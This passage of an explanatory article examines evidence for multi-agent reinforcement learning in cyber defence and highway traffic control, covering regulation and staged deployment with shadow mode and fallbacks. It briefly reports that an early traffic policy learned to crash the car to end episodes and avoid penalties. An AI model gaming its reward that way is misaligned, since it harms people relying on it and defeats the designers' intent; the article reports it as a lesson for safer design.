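| 100% | 0.9995 | 99.90–99.95% |

Wilson and colleagues write that the defenders won over 97.5 per cent of episodes when the chance of an alert was 75 per cent. The average scores alone don't establish this, because some episodes may have been draws. They do show that the defenders lost at most 2.3 per cent of episodes, which matters more to an operator than the difference between a win and a draw.

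The larger weakness is that the simulator drops alerts at random. A real attacker would look for a method that the alarm system doesn't detect, and could then use it on one device after another. The defenders scored about 0.5 when they received no alerts, which means nearly every episode was a draw. A fairer test would let an attacker learn to avoid the alerts. The comparison of MAPPO with independent PPO also doesn't show whether either is better than a fixed response plan written by security staff.

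Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues studied a larger office-style network, from a public contest called CAGE Challenge 4, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*. Five agents defend the network against a scripted attacker while simulated employees try to work. The team starts with a score of 0 and loses points whenever the employees can't do their jobs, so 0 is an upper bound on the return. The best achievable return may be below 0, since some disruption could be unavoidable.

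Rigoni and colleagues compared algorithms over five training runs each. Methods based on PPO did best, and independent PPO slightly outperformed MAPPO, whereas MAPPO did better on the simulated ship. Neither result is enough to establish which of the two is better. Rigoni and colleagues tuned the learning rate and discount factor on independent PPO, which may have put MAPPO at a disadvantage. All their methods did worse than the contest's best entries.

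Rigoni and colleagues then examined what the trained agents did. The agents tended to respond more strongly once the attacker had gained access to a machine. But they often kept analysing a machine that the attacker already fully controlled, when they should have removed the attacker. The researchers found no consistent link between the attacker's moves and the agents' reactions, and judged the policies not yet suitable for real-world use. Such inspection is valuable because an average score can't reveal this behaviour.

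One response to adaptive attackers is to train the defenders against an attacker that also learns. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2024) does this in a simulated industrial network, where a coordinator oversees several local defenders. The paper reports better detection and faster responses than with ordinary MARL. It also states a theorem that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, but only sketches the proof. The sketch relies on each agent improving its own return, but the earlier results on linear quadratic games show that agents can do this and still end up in a cycle.

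A second theorem, on resilience, states that under certain conditions the long-run share of compromised subsystems is strictly less than 1. A network in which attackers permanently hold 99 of 100 subsystems would satisfy this bound. An operator needs a much lower limit that also holds for attackers trained after the defenders' training has ended.

Automatic action is easiest to justify where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, such as when an agent isolates an employee's laptop for ten minutes. Isolating a controller for a ship's propulsion could do as much harm as the attack it was meant to stop.

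### A hundred cars on a highway

Simulated results may not hold on real roads. In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with learned cruise controllers into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to save fuel for everyone on the road by smoothing stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly halts and restarts for no visible reason.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes training with only one agent. In the simulator, an automated car followed a recording of a real car's movements, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The researchers then copied the policy to every car. The cars didn't communicate with one another, but a central server sent them target speeds. The test is therefore evidence about many copies of one policy sharing a road, rather than agents that learned together.

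In early simulations, the policy crashed the car because a crash ended the episode and avoided further penalties. The final version could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, which kept its standard safety functions. The speed setting also had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed.

In a simulation of congested traffic, this controller improved fuel economy by 9.1 per cent when 4 per cent of the cars were automated. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports simulated fuel savings of over 15 per cent for related controllers in traffic with many waves and the same share of automated cars. The project report *CIRCLES* puts the local share of automated cars on the real highway at more than 2 per cent.

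The field data can't confirm these savings, because nobody knows how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the automated cars. Traffic differed too much from day to day for a direct comparison, and Tuesday, the baseline day, had bad weather. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest automated car. In slower traffic, a measure of variation in speed and acceleration was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres than between 300 and 600 metres. Estimated fuel use was also lower close behind an automated car.

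One would expect this pattern if the automated cars were smoothing the traffic. But these cars weren't spread through the traffic at random, so the vehicles close behind them may have differed from others in other ways. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would have given stronger evidence.

The test also doesn't show that learning was necessary. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a hand-designed controller from the same experiment. A single car using that controller in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed in the traffic around it.

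The field test clearly exposed several faults. On Monday, the speed setting in a trial group of five cars defaulted to 59 mph when a car was at a complete stop. On Wednesday, the system mistook some eastbound locations for westbound ones, and the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, when more than 80 cars depended on the server, it responded slowly or not at all because one of its database queries kept growing.

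None of these faults came from the neural network, and a traffic simulator would probably not have revealed them. The server failures also show how agents can fail together in practice. They were tolerable because each car still had its cruise control and a human driver.

### Learned speed limits in daily use

The same highway has a multi-agent system in regular operation. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agents that set the speed limits shown on overhead signs along 17 miles of road. The system went live on 8 March 2024 and was still running when the paper came out a year later. The grid and cyber-defence studies published in 2026, by contrast, took place in simulators.

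Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph, using readings from nearby sensors and the limit chosen for the next sign down the road. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with MAPPO in a simulator and gave the resulting policy to all 67 agents. Before the policy took control, they ran it on live traffic data for more than two months without displaying the limits it chose.

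Fixed rules restrict what the signs can show. A filter removes any choice more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign, so that limits fall gradually as drivers approach a jam. Other rules prevent the limits from differing too much from actual traffic speeds, exceeding the legal maximum or briefly rising between two lower limits.

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's decisions went uncorrected up to 98 per cent of the time. That figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum and averages over the whole day, including quiet hours when 70 mph is an easy choice. On the eastbound side at peak times, the rules changed 13.5 per cent of decisions. The 98 per cent figure also doesn't count choices that the filter had already removed. The performance on the road therefore reflects the policy and the rules together.

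Zhang and colleagues compared the agents with the rule-based program they replaced by running both on the same sensor data for 15 weekday mornings. Only the agents controlled the signs. The agents correctly warned of slow traffic ahead in 88.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.4 per cent for the older program, with almost the same rate of false warnings. This is good evidence of an improvement, because both methods faced the same traffic and separate high-resolution cameras provided the measurements. Scoring the agents with the roadside sensors that also supply their inputs gave a misleading 98.0 per cent.

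Giving the agents the camera data as input raised the rate of correct warnings to 94.0 per cent. Nearly half of the missed warnings were therefore due to coarse sensor data, so better sensors may help as much as better training.

The effect on crashes is much less certain. The table compares the year before variable speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after. For the earlier year, Zhang and colleagues calculated when the system would have lowered the limit.

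| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When limits were lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. The paper's headline figure of a 26 per cent reduction appears to come from adding the 14 per cent fall in the first row to the 12 per cent rise in the second. If crashes happen independently, even the fall in the first row could be due to chance. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 per month, which is harder to put down to chance. But the learned agents set the limits for less than four months of the second year, and the older program set them the rest of the time, so these figures provide little evidence about the benefit of learning.

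The results also don't show how close the agents are to the best possible control. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) provides a possible benchmark: it uses a model to estimate that, on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the same highway, optimal speed limits could have removed 58.5 per cent of all delay over the days studied. Researchers could measure how much of this reduction the agents achieve, though the answer would depend on how well the model predicts real drivers' behaviour.

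Even so, the decision to use these agents is defensible without an optimality guarantee. They gave better warnings than the previous system, the rules limit the signs to legal values, and drivers can still see the road if a sign is wrong. Using the same policy to control the cars' brakes would require far stronger evidence.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some uses of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. These include AI safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. Systems must resist manipulation and cope as well as possible with errors and faults,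 for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Other articles require risk management and human oversight.

The Act doesn't require optimality. A provider could comply with a policy known to be 10 per cent below the optimum, as long as it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and the remaining risks are acceptable. A proof of optimality would not be enough for compliance, because it wouldn't show how the system performs with a broken sensor.

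Under the original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a provider needs to check the current timetable. The Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity from this category, so agents that defend a network may not count as high-risk safety components.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. It recommends that operators understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, test it thoroughly, keep people responsible for safety and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary and does not call for optimality.

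### Matching claims to evidence

An operator may need several different claims about a learned team, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agents never break a stated rule | A shield, or a proof that covers the policy in use | The real system may behave differently from the model |
| They fail in fewer than one episode in a million | About three million independent test episodes without a failure | Real conditions may include events missing from the tests |
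| They do better than the current controller | A comparison in the same conditions, with independent measurements | Both controllers may be poor |
| They are close to the best achievable result | A return close to a valid upper bound | The reward may leave out something important |
| They withstand attackers | An upper limit on what any attacker can achieve; failed attacks by newly trained adversaries are weaker evidence | The attacker may have options that the analysis left out |
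| They work with other companies' equipment | Tests with that equipment, or with varied partners absent from training | The other companies may change their software |
| They won't all fail at once | Tests that disable shared servers, sensors and networks, plus an independent backup | The backup may share a hidden weakness |
| Retraining will produce equally good agents | Results from many training seeds | The new version still needs its own safety tests |
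| Results from the simulator hold in the field | A field trial that switches the agents on and off at random | Conditions may change after the trial |

Few operators need every row. A company that uses agents to schedule maintenance may care mainly about cost compared with its current plan. A grid operator needs the rows on rules, rare failures and shared failures before the row on optimality.

### Handing over control in stages

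Some of this evidence can come only from the real system, so operators need a way to collect it without risking serious harm. Marchesini and colleagues suggest starting with offline simulation, then running agents in shadow mode and adding safety filters before wider use. In shadow mode, the agents receive live data and propose actions, but the existing controller or a human operator makes the decisions.

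This first stage can reveal faulty inputs, slow responses and obviously bad proposals, but it can't show what would have happened if the agents had been in charge. If an agent proposes switching a power line and the operator declines, the next proposal is for a grid in which the line was never switched, so the agent's plan remains untested. The stage also provides limited evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, a full year without a bad day shows only that at most about 0.8 per cent of days are bad.

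The next stage gives the agents authority over a few actions whose worst effects are acceptable. On the highway, they may change a sign but not a car's speed. In a computer network, they might isolate ordinary workstations but leave decisions about critical machines to staff. On a grid, they might adjust batteries within a narrow range. Engineers should test the agents with these restrictions in place, since the grid experiment in which agents acted only in emergencies shows how much a restriction can affect performance.

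The agents also need a fallback controller that can take over in time. In the simulated grids, a line disconnects after more than three five-minute steps of overload, so a fallback that starts at the first overload has about 15 minutes to correct the problem. If it waits for the line to disconnect, other lines may already be overloaded. The handover should happen while the fallback can still keep the system safe, and checking this requires the same calculation that a shield performs. The fallback also shouldn't depend on the server, sensors or neural network whose failure would trigger it.

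Monitoring continues for as long as the agents are in use. On Interstate 24, a useful warning sign would be the fixed rules overriding the agents more often than usual for that time of day. Operators should decide in advance at what override rate to return control to the older program. They also need to treat each new version as a new controller. By December 2024, the highway system had gone through 16 software releases. Zhang and colleagues describe testing with live data for about a month before a release, then checking that the new version works with the traffic centre's software. A copy of the system runs alongside the live one so that engineers can find faults quickly.
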